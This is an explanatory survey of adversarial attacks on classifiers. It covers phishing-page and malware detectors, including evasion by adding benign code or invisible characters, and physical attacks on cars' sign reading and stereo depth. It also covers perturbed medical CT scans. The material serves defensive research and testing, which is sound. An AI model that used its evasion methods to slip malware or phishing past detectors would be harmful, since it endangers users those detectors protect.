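| Look up the genuine domains | The list includes a domain that the brand no longer owns | The brand has a new or regional domain that isn't on the list |
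| Compare the address | An attacker has put the page on the brand's own site | The detector misreads which part of the address identifies the owner |

A long web address can contain a familiar name without belonging to the name's owner. For example, the owner of example.net also controls paypal.com.example.net. A detector that only looks for "paypal.com" somewhere in the address would wrongly accept it.

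### How well phishing detectors work

Ji and Kim (2025), in *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?*, tested detectors on 19,131 real phishing pages from 2024 and 243 legitimate pages. The language models received each page's address, screenshot and code. *PhishIntention* is a reference-based detector that also checks whether a page asks for login details.

| Detector | Phishing pages flagged | Genuine pages flagged | Genuine pages marked uncertain |
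|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.9% | 2.9% | 22.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 90.5% | 6.2% | 4.5% |
| Phishpedia | 35.2% | 2.5% | 0% |
| Phishpedia with a longer brand list | 43.2% | 1.2% | 0% |
| PhishIntention | 27.9% | 0.4% | 0% |

The original reference lists covered only 53 of the 253 brands in the phishing pages. Ji and Kim added 190 more, so that the lists covered every brand whose website was still active. This raised Phishpedia's detection rate by only eight percentage points, so the short list was not the main reason it missed phishing pages.

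Even with the longer list, Phishpedia missed about 57% of the phishing pages, but only about 11% of the pages had no logo. At least four-fifths of the pages it missed therefore had a logo, so missing logos weren't the main problem either. Real logos vary in colour, shape and size, and a detector can find one without matching it to the version on its list.

The language models did much better because they can already recognize many brands and can use other clues, such as the text and the address. But their false alarms matter more than they appear to in the table. If one in every 1,000 pages that people visit were a phishing page, then among 100,000 pages GPT-4.1 would catch about 94 of the 100 phishing pages and wrongly flag about 2,900 genuine ones, so only about 3% of its warnings would be correct. This estimate is rough, since the 2.9% false alarm rate comes from just seven wrongly flagged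 pages. GPT-4.1 also took about five seconds per page, compared with about one second for Phishpedia.

Ji and Kim grouped similar-looking phishing pages and kept at most three from each group, so the test gives rare designs as much weight as common ones, regardless of how often people encounter them. Newer language models have also since replaced the two in the table.

In *PHISHGEN* (October 2026), Ji, Kim and colleagues tested Phishpedia on pages that language models had generated to imitate Amazon, Facebook, PayPal and Wells Fargo. They compared these pages with 64 phishing kits, ready-made packages that criminals use to set up fake pages.

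| | Generated pages | Real phishing kits |
|---|---|---|
| Number tested | 28,121 | 64 |
| Brand name found in the text | 84.4% | 90.6% |
| Logo recognised | 18.2% | 42.2% |
| Flagged by Phishpedia | 15.5% | 53.1% |

Ji and colleagues attribute much of the low detection rate to missing logos. The kits usually contain the brand's own image files, while the language models had to recreate the logos in code and often left them out. The Facebook pages made by GPT-4.1 fit this explanation, since 84.6% had a recognisable logo and Phishpedia flagged 87.5%. A detector that also read the text could have identified the brand on many of the pages without logos.

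Other results don't fit as well. Llama 4 produced a recognisable logo on 44.3% of its PayPal pages, but Phishpedia flagged only 1.9%. For Wells Fargo, the program that measured logos recognised none, even in the 19 real kits, yet Phishpedia flagged nine of those kits. Because Phishpedia works by matching logos, the measuring program probably missed some. The study therefore can't show exactly how many pages Phishpedia missed because they lacked logos.

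The 15.5% figure also includes many poor imitations. "Valid" meant only that a page displayed properly. People who compared a sample of the pages with the real sites rated their similarity at 2.02 out of 5 on average. GPT-5 mostly produced generic login pages that didn't name the brand, which leaves a reference-based detector with no brand to identify. Missing such a page matters less if few people would mistake it for the real site.

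GPT-4.1's pages got the highest similarity scores. Phishpedia flagged 67% of them across all four brands, a much higher rate than for the whole collection, but it missed nearly two-thirds of GPT-4.1's Wells Fargo pages.

### What real attackers do

Most research on images assumes an attacker who computes gradients or runs many automated trials. The known cases of deceptive text and addresses used much simpler methods. The false PayPal address of 2000 needed one capital letter. In 2018, developers of the spam filter SpamAssassin discussed scam emails that contained invisible characters. Late that year, according to *Fall of Giants* (2021), the security company Avanan found that attackers had got phishing links past the filters in Microsoft's Office 365 by inserting such characters.

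The phishing kits also show little sign of being tailored to evade detectors. Many contained the brand's logo in a form that software could recognise, although Phishpedia looks for such logos. Their makers may care more about convincing victims than about avoiding one detector. Phishpedia's results on the 2024 collection show that ordinary phishing pages often go undetected, so attackers may have little reason to do anything more elaborate.

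These cases can't show how rare sophisticated attacks are, because they include only attacks that someone noticed, and a finished page or message usually doesn't show how its maker chose the changes.

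## Malware that resembles harmless software

Whether a program is malware depends on what it does when it runs, but many detectors never run it. They use static analysis, which examines the file for signs that tend to accompany harmful behavior, because this method is fast and safe and takes little computing power.

The signs a malware detector relies on can be misleading. A spying app and an ordinary messaging app, for example, may both ask for permission to read text messages. Other signs have nothing to do with harm. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019) mention in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* that a malware detector's verdict depended critically on whether a PDF document contained fonts.

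Files that look very different can also do the same thing. In *AsmRAG*, Karbab (2026) compares two short pieces of code that scramble data in the same way. One of them keeps the data in a different part of the processor, writes the number 5A (in base 16) as 90 (in base 10), and includes an instruction that does nothing. Karbab treats two programs as equivalent if they make the same sequence of meaningful changes to the computer's state. A detector fooled by such a rewrite has made a sensitivity error.

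### From a program to a list of numbers

Pierazzi and colleagues distinguish the problem space, which contains real objects such as programs, from the feature space, which contains the lists of numbers that a classifier takes as input. A feature mapping φ turns a program z into a list x = φ(z), and the classifier labels the list. Drebin, a widely used mapping for Android apps, records which of many features an app has. If the features were "reads messages", "uses the camera" and "contacts a certain server", an app with only the first and third would become (1, 0, 1).

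*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) reports a test of Android malware detectors in which a standard list of 10,000 features covered only about 27% of the features in a typical new app. A detector that uses this list can't tell apart two apps that differ only in features missing from the list.

Turning the numbers back into a program is even harder. An attacker who can see inside the detector can calculate a change δ to the numbers that would lower the score, but there may be no program whose numbers are x + δ. Suppose one feature records whether a Windows program uses a certain software library, and another records whether it uses a function from that library. If the attacker changes the first from 1 to 0 and leaves the second at 1, no program can match the result.

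Real changes also have side effects. Adding one feature may require supporting code that has features of its own, so the altered program z' has the numbers:

φ(z') = x + δ + η

Here η stands for the side effects, which can move the score in either direction. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that an attack on a real program is possible only if some permitted change to its numbers would fool the detector. The existence of such a change guarantees that an attack is possible only if the attacker can produce every permitted change to the numbers by altering the program. Digital images meet this condition because an attacker can set each pixel separately, but programs generally don't.

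A test that alters only the numbers representing a program can therefore exaggerate the danger. In *Towards Certified Malware Detection*, Giri, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2026) used a tool that rewrites a program's code without changing what it does. An ordinary detector still caught 99.80% of the rewritten malware. Its detection rate fell to 84.14% only when the researchers also corrupted 40% of the groups of numbers, a change that doesn't correspond to any particular edit to a program. The corruption caused most of the drop, although the paper concludes that rewriting significantly weakened the ordinary detector.

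### Four conditions for a realistic attack

Pierazzi and colleagues set out four conditions that an altered object must meet. The table compares them with the usual assumptions about images.

| Condition | Program | Image with a small perturbation budget |
|---|---|---|
| Available changes | The attacker must be able to make the change, perhaps without the original source code | Any pixel can change within the budget |
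| Preserved behaviour | The program must still do what it did before | Researchers assume that a small change keeps the meaning |
| Plausibility | A person who inspects the program shouldn't find it odd | Researchers assume that a small change is hard to notice |
| Survival of preprocessing | The change must survive automatic cleaning, such as the removal of code that never runs | The change must survive steps such as compression, which a small budget doesn't ensure |

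For images, the distance budget stands in for the first three conditions. It does this poorly for programs, as Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025) explain in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*. Victims don't look at a program's bytes, so malware that has doubled in size is just as useful to the attacker, but even a tiny change can stop a program from working.

Preserved behaviour is hard to establish. Pierazzi and colleagues define it as the original and altered programs giving the same results on a set of tests, but the programs could still behave differently in cases the tests don't cover. Plausibility often requires human judgement. The preprocessing condition ruled out some earlier attacks, which only declared extra permissions that the app never used, because a simple program can find and delete those.

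These conditions make attacks harder but not impossible. In experiments with about 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues met the conditions by adding working code from harmless apps to malware. The altered apps evaded a leading detector and a version of it hardened against attack. Each altered app took a few minutes to produce on average.

### How additions outweigh the evidence

Adding content to a malicious program is often safer for attackers than removing it, because removal might break the harmful part. This tactic works against any detector that treats ordinary-looking content as evidence that a program is harmless. Lowd and Meek described the same weakness in spam filters in 2005, getting spam through by adding words common in legitimate email.

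Suppose two detectors each give an app 3 points for reading text messages and 2 for contacting an unfamiliar server, and flag any app that scores at least 3. Detector A also subtracts half a point for each ordinary feature, such as a help page, while Detector B ignores ordinary features.

| App | Suspicious points | Ordinary features | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spying app | 5 | 2 | 4, flagged | 5, flagged |
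| The same app with four additions | 5 | 6 | 2, missed | 5, flagged |
| Legitimate backup app | 5 | 6 | 2, passed | 5, false alarm |

Detector B is monotone, which here means that adding content never lowers its score, so adding help pages can't hide the spying app, however many there are.

The last row shows the drawback of Detector B, which catches the disguised spying app but wrongly flags the backup app. Detector A clears the backup app but misses the spying app. The two apps have the same suspicious points and the same number of ordinary features, so a detector that uses only these numbers can't separate them. Raising Detector B's threshold above 5 would clear the backup app, but the spying app would then pass even without a disguise. A better detector needs a feature that the spying app has and the backup app lacks.

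### Detectors that are robust by design

Gimenez and colleagues turn this idea into a general guarantee. Let M be the set of changes that an attacker can make, f the detector's scoring rule and τ the score at which it flags a program. The detector is robust if, for every program P and every program P' that the attacker can make from P using M:

f(φ(P)) ≥ τ implies f(φ(P')) ≥ τ

A flagged program stays flagged after any number of permitted changes if no change in M decreases a feature and the score never falls when a feature increases. Unlike the certificates for image classifiers described earlier, this guarantee has no distance limit.

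Gimenez and colleagues also show that every robust detector is equivalent to a monotone one that uses suitably transformed features. For example, the robust detector's own verdict can serve as the feature, since no permitted change can turn it from "malicious" to "harmless". The result does not show how to find suitable features.

The choice of features matters as much as the scoring rule. Many detectors measure each character's share of a file's text, and an attacker can lower one character's share by adding others. Gimenez and colleagues chose 40 features that are hard to reduce automatically, such as the number of sections in the file and the number of outside functions it uses. The guarantee assumes that the attacker doesn't have the malware's source code, since an attacker with the code can remove functions and lower those counts.

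They compared these features with EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features of Windows files. For each detector, they ran eight automated attacks on 200 malware samples that it had caught. The table shows results for gradient-boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small decision trees. AUC is the chance that the detector gives a random malicious file a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing would give 50%.

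| Features | Scoring rule | AUC | Samples that no attack disguised |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMBER | Ordinary | 97.5% | 75.0% |
| EMBER | Monotone | 92.7% | 73.5% |
| 40 chosen features | Ordinary | 92.3% | 99.0% |
| 40 chosen features | Monotone | 76.2% | 100% |

A monotone rule gave no protection with EMBER's features, because attackers can lower many of them. With the chosen features, an ordinary rule already resisted 99% of attacks. Making the rule monotone guaranteed resistance but lowered AUC by 16 points, so someone who can tolerate a few evasions may well prefer the ordinary rule. But each attack had only a minute, so a determined attacker might evade the ordinary rule more often than the 99% suggests.

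The researchers also built a detector that learns from examples of altered malware which features to combine. If an attacker replaces one function with an equivalent one, the count of the first falls, but the combined count of both doesn't. This detector's AUC was 93.0%, and 96.0% of the samples resisted every attack. Its protection depends on its examples, since an attacker may use a change that none of them contain.

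### Making the guarantee cheaper

Herzog and colleagues reduced the cost in November 2026 with a detector called MalSets. It handles each feature of an app separately:

1. A text model turns the feature's name into an embedding, so the detector can use names that never appeared in its training data.
2. A small neural network turns the embedding into 200 numbers.
3. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps the largest number that any feature produced.
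4. It multiplies these 200 maxima by weights that are never negative and adds them up.

If a suspicious feature produces 0.9 in some position, adding a feature that produces 0.2 there leaves the maximum at 0.9. Only the last step has to be monotone. The network in step 2 can be as flexible as the designers like, because adding a feature doesn't change its output for the others.

The researchers trained detectors on Google Play apps from 2021 and tested them on apps from July 2022 to December 2024, updating the detectors each month on 400 newly labelled apps. Attackers could add up to 100 pieces of code from harmless apps to each malicious one. F1 is a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses malware or raises false alarms. The last column shows results when attackers altered all the malware and the monthly updates included altered apps.

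| Detector | F1 with no attack | Strongest attack succeeds | F1 under continued attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone last step | 48.1 | 96.5% | 36.7 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |
| DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network | 37.5 | 100% | 17.4 |
| Monotone gradient-boosted trees | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |

With the guarantee, MalSets scores about ten points lower when nobody attacks but slightly higher when everyone does, so which version is better depends on how many malware authors disguise their programs in this way. MalSets also does much better than the older monotone detector, partly because it can use every feature. Herzog and colleagues calculate that when a monotone detector uses only the standard 10,000 features, 32% of malware is like the spying app above, in that a harmless app has all the same evidence against it. With every feature, the figure is 3%.

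The F1 scores are low for all the detectors, partly because malware makes up only about 10% of the apps and keeps changing. The labels are also approximate. An app counted as malware if at least two antivirus programs flagged it, so a detector could lose points when its result differed from theirs, even if it was right about what the app does.

The guarantee covers additions only. It doesn't apply if the attacker removes or hides malicious features, or tampers with the training data.

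Giri and colleagues offer a guarantee based on distance instead. Their detector labels many randomly altered copies of the numbers that describe a file and takes a majority vote. In their worked example, 90 of 100 copies are labeled "malicious", and the guarantee covers changes up to a Euclidean distance of 0.23. If one of the numbers is a plain count of the file's sections, adding a single section changes it by 1, which is more than the guarantee covers. The formula for the distance also comes from work that added random noise to every number. Giri and colleagues set some numbers to zero and add noise to only a tenth of the rest, so it is doubtful that the proof applies to their detector.

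### Training on altered malware

The labels used in adversarial training are more certain for malware than for images. If an attacker only adds content to a program and the harmful part still works, the altered program is still malicious, so the training doesn't give the detector a wrong label.

*REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) hardened seven Android malware detectors over 15 rounds of attack and retraining. It compared two attacks with access to the detector's internals. The greedy attack always chooses the addition to the program that lowers the detector's score most. The learned attack uses a neural network trained on many programs and tries a wider variety of additions.

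| Training | Greedy attack succeeds | Learned attack succeeds | F1 on ordinary apps in the first month |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | not reported | not reported | 80.4 |
| Greedy attack | 35.6% | 62.4% | 77.3 |
| Learned attack | 16.3% | 9.9% | 74.8 |

Training against the learned attack gave better protection against both attacks but lowered F1 by nearly six points. McFadden and colleagues attribute the better protection to the learned attack's variety, because the greedy attack repeatedly makes the same few additions. These results are averages, and one detector trained against the learned attack still missed 51.2% of the malware that the greedy attack had altered.

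The protection also depended heavily on which additions the detectors were trained on. In another test, the researchers trained them on only half of the available additions. The learned attack succeeded 8.7% of the time with the same half, but 91.3% of the time with all of them. A monotone detector doesn't have this weakness, since its guarantee covers additions that nobody has thought of yet.

Regular retraining can help when it includes attacked apps. Over three years, detectors updated monthly with both new apps and attacked versions had an average F1 of 49.0, and the learned attack succeeded 0.6% of the time. With ordinary monthly updates, F1 was 49.8 and the attack succeeded 98.2% of the time. But the attacker never adapted to the updated detectors, so 0.6% is probably too low.

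*Phantomware* (Rullo, October 2026) describes a way to harden a malware detector without producing any altered malware. The method takes the detector's internal representations of harmless files and shifts them in the direction that distinguishes malware. The detector then learns to label the shifted representations "malicious". They don't correspond to any real programs, which is acceptable for training, though an attack would fail without a real program.

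Rullo tested the method on MalConv, a neural network that reads a file's raw bytes. The test simulated the arrival of new malware families with only five known samples each. Across 57 families, the share of new samples detected rose from 89% to 98%, but the false alarm rate also rose, from under 1% to between 1% and 8%, depending on the family. On a computer with 10,000 harmless files, that would be 100 to 800 false alarms. The hardened detectors also caught 96% of 1,961 adversarial samples, but those attacks had targeted the original detector, so the result doesn't show how well the hardened detectors would resist attacks aimed at them.

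### An evading version need not exist

Rullo also argues that an attacker may have nothing to find. For a piece of malware m and a detector D, let V(m) be the set of all programs that keep m's harmful function. The versions that evade the detector are:

E(m, D) = the programs m' in V(m) that D labels harmless

The definition allows this set to be empty. A detector that flags every program makes it empty, though such a detector is useless. If the attacker can only make additions, no version of malware that a monotone detector flags can evade it. Even when an evading version exists, no fixed number of attempts is guaranteed to find it.

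This logical point doesn't show how often real detectors are safe. In Rullo's experiments, individual attack methods often failed, and two found no evading version for at least 98% of the malware samples. But when Rullo combined all the methods, only 1.7% of the samples had no version that evaded MalConv, so a single failed attack is weak evidence that a detector is secure. Rullo did not run the altered files to check that they still worked, so the true share of samples with no working evading version could be higher than 1.7%.

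### Watching what the program does

If harm lies in behaviour, a detector can run each program and watch what it does. Dynamic analysis does this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the program can't damage anything important. Rewriting the code no longer helps the attacker much, because the detector examines actions instead of bytes. But as Gimenez and colleagues note, dynamic analysis takes more time and equipment, and malware can check whether it is running in a virtual machine or under observation and then behave differently.

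Even if nobody has tried to hide what a program does, a test run shows only what it did on that occasion. If a calendar app displays a greeting only on 1 January, a test on any other day will miss it. Longer and more varied tests reveal more of what a program does, but they can't cover every date, input and setting.

Analysing the code can't fully close this gap either. Pierazzi and colleagues point out that semantic equivalence is generally undecidable, which means no procedure can determine for every pair of programs whether they do the same thing. A simple argument shows why questions about behaviour have this limit. Suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will ever display the word "hello". We could then write a program that runs the checker on a copy of itself, stops if the checker outputs yes, and displays "hello" if it outputs no. The checker is wrong either way,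 so it can't exist. The same reasoning rules out a checker that can always determine whether a program will carry out a harmful action.

This rules out a checker that always finishes and is right about every possible program. A detector can still be right about nearly all the programs people use. If it can't classify a program, it can treat the program as suspicious and accept more false alarms. The limit affects attackers too, because they have no general way to prove that a heavily altered program still works as intended.

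Karbab's detector examines what each function in a program does without running the code. It uses a language model trained on code to turn each function into an embedding, then looks for known malicious functions with similar embeddings. In a test with 40,814 files, its F1 was about 96. An analyst can also see which known function caused the match.

But an embedding still measures resemblance, and small edits can reverse the meaning of code as easily as that of a sentence. The final verdict also depends on what share of the program's functions look malicious, and adding harmless functions lowers that share. Karbab filters out familiar library code first, but that can't remove every harmless function. Flagging a program for a single close match would avoid this dilution, but then one mistaken match would cause a false alarm.

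## Consequences and testing in driving, medicine and other critical uses

Suppose a classifier gets one in 1,000 ordinary cases wrong. It handles 100,000 cases, an attacker chooses 100 of them, and the classifier gets 60 of those wrong.

| | Cases | Mistakes | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cases | 99,900 | about 100 | 99.9% |
| Cases the attacker chose | 100 | 60 | 40% |
| All cases | 100,000 | about 160 | 99.84% |

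Without the attacker, accuracy would have been 99.90%. The difference is only 0.06 percentage points, although the attack worked more often than not.

Average accuracy predicts performance well when future cases resemble the test cases and nobody interferes. But an attacker looks for inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and can reuse any that work. If such inputs made up a tenth of all cases, the accuracy of an otherwise nearly perfect classifier would fall to about 90%. The average also counts every mistake equally, so a missed stop sign lowers it no more than a misfiled photo does.

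Robust accuracy has a similar weakness because it is an average over test images. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, note that a score of 90% does not show which images are easiest to attack. To look for weak spots, they gave 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels before adversarial training, choosing images likely to lie close to a boundary between classes. They then took the images for which the network had learned the wrong label and searched for a perturbation of up to 8/255 that restored the right one. The search succeeded for 91.10% of these images, whereas a standard attack with the same limit succeeded on 36.82% of ordinary ones.

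The gap shows that a network's answers can change far more easily on some group of inputs than they do on average. The 91% isn't the rate at which an attacker would fool a deployed network, because the researchers planted the mistakes and the perturbations pushed the network towards the correct answer.

### From a misread sign to a car's behaviour

A wrong label causes harm only when something acts on it. In a typical car, a camera takes a series of pictures, a detector finds the sign in each one, and a classifier labels it. Other software combines the results from several pictures and decides whether to warn the driver or brake. Any of these steps can filter out an error. The harm also depends on the kind of error. A car that misses a stop sign may drive into a junction without stopping, while one that detects a nonexistent stop sign may brake suddenly in front of other traffic.

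In the best-known experiments, described in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers that looked like graffiti on a real stop sign. They had full knowledge of the classifiers and computed patterns that would work from many distances and angles. They aimed to make one classifier read the sign as a speed limit of 45 and another as a limit of 80. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, later tried this method and two others on cars sold to the public.

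| Test | Distance and conditions | System | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues, camera standing still | 1.5–12 m, 15 combinations of distance and angle | Two classifiers built by the researchers | Intended wrong label in 100% of positions for one and 80% for the other |
| Eykholt and colleagues, camera on a moving car | From about 76 m until the car passed the sign, 0–20 mph, straight track | The same two classifiers | Intended wrong label in 84.8% and 87.5% of sampled frames |
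| Wang and colleagues | From about 50 m until the car passed the sign, 5 mph, sunny afternoons | Sign-reading systems of four production cars from 2023–24 | 2 of 30 combinations succeeded |

The 2017 tests covered only the classifiers. A phone mounted on the car filmed the sign, the researchers cropped the sign out of each picture by hand, and no system in the car used the results. When they cropped the pictures less exactly, the intended label appeared only about 70% of the time with one classifier and 60% with the other.

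*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) argued that a car's software must first find the sign in the whole picture, and found that the altered signs did not fool the detectors that do this. Eykholt and colleagues replied that they had studied only classifiers, and they later adapted their method to fool a detector. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's complete sign-reading system in real driving.

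Wang and colleagues' results suggest that such successes don't carry over easily from one car to another. The researchers didn't know how the cars' software worked, so they computed the stickers with two public models and relied on the stickers fooling the cars too. Using three methods with each model gave six kinds of altered sign. The four cars had five sign-reading functions between them, two for stop signs and three for 25 mph limits. The researchers tested all 30 combinations of sign and function three times each.

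Two of the 30 combinations worked every time, both on the same car's stop-sign function, and the rest never worked. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' tests of transfer. A success meant that the car failed to show the driver the sign when it should have. The experiment therefore tested complete sign-reading systems in real cars, but not whether a car would stop.

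Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is one reason for the low rate. They showed a sign to each parked car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still had the sign in memory.

When a car stores the signs it has detected, it is harder to hide a sign from it and easier to fake one. Suppose a car has 20 frames in which to detect a sign, and an attack has a 90% chance of hiding the sign in each frame. The car will miss the sign completely only if the attack works in all 20 frames, which happens with probability 0.9²⁰, or 12%. An attack that fakes a sign needs to work only once, so a 10% chance in each frame gives it an 88% chance of success overall. Real frames are not independent, which changes the figures but not the direction of the effect.

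However, memory can't explain all the attacks' failures, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the only car that was fooled had it. Differences between the public models and the cars' own software probably mattered too.

Some newer designs lack this protection because their model chooses each action from the current picture alone. In *Semantic Router* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a single perturbation made the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL give a different attacker-chosen answer for each kind of scene. It succeeded 93% of the time with two kinds of scene and 66% with five. These were digital tests of the model alone, and the attacker had full access to it.

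### Stripes that change the apparent distance

A car can also misjudge how far away something is. Stereo vision uses two cameras side by side, and the closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two pictures. If f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the cameras and d the difference in position, then:

distance = f × B / d

Suppose the focal length f is 1,000 pixels and the cameras are 0.5 metres apart. If an object's position differs by 20 pixels between the two pictures, the object is 1,000 × 0.5 / 20 = 25 metres away. To find this difference, the software looks for the patch in the right-hand picture that best matches a patch in the left-hand one. If the object has stripes that repeat every five pixels, a difference of 15 or 25 pixels matches as well as 20 does, which would put the object at 33 or 20 metres. If the software chose the 25-pixel match, a car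 programmed to brake for anything closer than 22 metres would brake for an object 25 metres away.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (September 2026) described tests of this weakness by a team led by Sara Rampazzi. The team projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle, and an autonomous vehicle's perception system judged part of it to be closer than it was. The error was large enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. The researchers found the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. They used simulations as well as a real vehicle and sensors at a controlled test site. The announcement gives no distance, speed or success rate, so we can't compare the result with the stop-sign tests.

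Repetition alone isn't always enough to distort a distance estimate. When a small patch carried a simple repeating pattern, the estimated distance was 7.1 metres and the true distance was 7. *DepthVanish* (2025), which reports this result, concludes that a small patch needs a more carefully structured pattern. This is compatible with the Florida finding that a small pattern can work if someone places it strategically.

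*Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) examined how errors in depth estimates affect driving decisions. The researchers designed a camouflage texture that made an object blend into the background in the depth estimate. When they ran complete driving software on the results, it missed obstacles and planned faulty paths. They tested the texture in simulations and on real stereo images, but not with a self-driving car approaching the object.

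The same error can occur without an attacker, because fences and other ordinary objects have regular stripes. Rampazzi's team therefore changed the software to recognise repeated patterns and avoid wrong matches, instead of only training AI models on more striped pictures.

### Medical scans

In medicine, an attacker usually has to alter a stored image rather than an object in the street. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* tested a model that locates a faint object in a computed tomography (CT) scan and rates how visible it is. Hospitals could use such ratings to choose the lowest radiation dose that still gives clear enough pictures. A hospital might choose a dose too low to show small lesions if the model overrates visibility, or give patients more radiation than they need if the model underrates it.

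The researchers scanned plastic blocks containing cylinders 3 to 7 mm wide, so no patients were involved. They altered the digital images with full knowledge of the model, so they tested one component, not a hospital's whole procedure.

A one-step attack altered the visibility rating in up to 75% of cases, using changes too faint for people to notice. It made the model misplace the object in about 25% of cases with small changes and 42% with moderate ones. An attack that searches for the smallest change that will fool the model succeeded 52% of the time on the rating and 55% on the location.

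These rates don't show how serious the errors were. The rating has four levels, from "not present" to "certainly present", and any change of level counted as a success. The attack also started from the model's own rating, which was sometimes wrong.

Adversarial training cut the success rate of the search-based attack to 7%, or 13% when the training also covered location. The model still did its normal task as well as before. However, the 7% figure doesn't apply to every attack, since the one-step attack succeeded about 60% of the time when each pixel could change by 0.1 on the image's normalised scale. Most of the 93 measurements of brightness and texture hardly differed between the original and altered images, so a simple check of overall image quality would probably miss these alterations.

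Like an attack, a real lesion can be a very small change to an image. In a picture covering 5 cm by 5 cm, a round lesion 3 mm across takes up about 0.3% of the area, yet it can change the diagnosis from healthy to ill. A defence that teaches the model to ignore every change of that size would also make it miss the lesion. The unchanged performance in the CT study is reassuring because the model's normal task is to find small, faint objects. A stricter test would use pairs of scans that are identical except for the object.

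Such look-alikes occur naturally, and a hospital will meet them every day. A deliberate attack requires someone with a motive who can intercept scans between the scanner and the software, such as an employee, a supplier or an intruder in the hospital's network. A clinic might want to bill for unnecessary treatment, or a company might want a better result in a drug trial. Someone with this access could often change the written report or swap in another patient's scan instead, which takes less skill. An invisible alteration is mainly useful when people will also look at the scan, because the picture still looks right.

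It is hard to see who would gain from attacking a model that rates image quality, so the tests matter more for finding out how sensitive the model is to accidental differences. The researchers suggest that adversarial training might also help with images from other scanners, but they used only one scanner.

### How likely are deliberate attacks?

Nearly all the evidence about attacks on driving and medical software comes from researchers, not from crimes or accidents, which is a good reason not to treat laboratory success rates as estimates of danger. Someone who wants to cause a crash can remove or cover a stop sign, which also works on human drivers. Attackers would also rarely profit from making a stranger's car misread a sign.

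The lack of known attacks is only weak evidence that they don't happen. Stickers that look like graffiti attract little attention, and investigators may record the result as an ordinary software error. Criminals do disguise phishing pages and malware, because they profit when the disguise works. The risk therefore depends on what an attacker can gain, and it could rise if software that reads images is used for more valuable decisions.

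Other sensors are a stronger reason to doubt that fooling a camera would make a car fail. If stripes make a car ahead look too close, radar or lidar, which measures distance with laser light, may still get the distance right. But a sensor helps only with what it measures, and radar can't read the number on a speed-limit sign. A second camera isn't an independent check on the stripes either, because the error comes from comparing the two cameras' pictures. Researchers have also attacked radar and lidar, although fooling several sensors at once is harder than fooling one.

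Human review can catch many attacks, because a person still recognises a stop sign with stickers on it, but the person must be looking and have time to act. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres every second, so a driver may be unable to respond to sudden braking. A radiologist who reads every scan before seeing the software's answer offers good protection, but this protection is lost if the software screens out some scans first.

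*Invisible Reflections* describes an attack that shines infrared laser light on road signs. Some cameras can detect this light but people can't see it, so a driver would notice only the car's mistake.

In driving, natural patterns and unusual conditions are probably a more common problem at present than deliberate attacks. Deliberate attacks deserve more weight where someone can easily submit many inputs and profit from one success.

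### A test for both kinds of error

A useful test has to include both changes that should leave the answer the same and changes that should alter it. For example, testers could make 100 edits that preserve the meaning of an input and 100 that change it, then run two classifiers on all 200.

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right after edits that preserve the meaning | 98 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
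| Right after edits that change the meaning | 10 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Right overall | 54% | 70% |

A conventional robustness score uses only the first row, so A scores 98% and B scores 60%. But A gets most of its score by rarely changing its answer, and it misses 90 of the 100 real changes. If the testers made one edit of each kind to the same 100 originals, they could also count how often a classifier got both right, as with contrast sets. A would get both right for at most 10 of the originals, and B for at least 40.

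The overall score isn't enough to choose between them either, because the two errors may have different costs and the two kinds of change may not be equally common. Let p be the share of changes that preserve the meaning, s the cost of a sensitivity error and v the cost of an invariance error. The average cost per input is:

A: 0.02 × p × s + 0.90 × (1 − p) × v

B: 0.40 × p × s + 0.20 × (1 − p) × v

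B has the lower loss when v/s is greater than about 0.54 × p/(1 − p). The table gives three examples, and in each a sensitivity error counts as a loss of 1 unit.

| Share of changes that alter the meaning | Cost of missing one | A's cost per 1,000 inputs | B's cost per 1,000 inputs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 460 | 300 | B |
| 1% | 10 | 110 | 416 | A |
| 1% | 100 | 920 | 596 | B |

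The last row might describe a program that compares a patient's new scan with an old one. Few of the differences are new lesions, but missing a lesion does far more harm than ordering an unnecessary check. The middle row might suit a program that sorts photographs for a magazine, where catching the occasional extra change isn't worth the time lost to frequent false alarms.

These calculations treat p as fixed, but an attacker will choose whichever kind of change works best. Against A, that is changing the meaning, which succeeds 90% of the time, and against B, it is preserving the meaning, which succeeds 40% of the time. Someone who expects attacks should therefore look at the worst row as well as the average cost.

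The result depends on the quality of the edits, so people or some other oracle must confirm whether each one changed the true label. A perfect score on 100 edits still leaves some doubt, because a classifier that fails on 3% of such edits has about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of passing all 100.

### Attacks aimed at the defence

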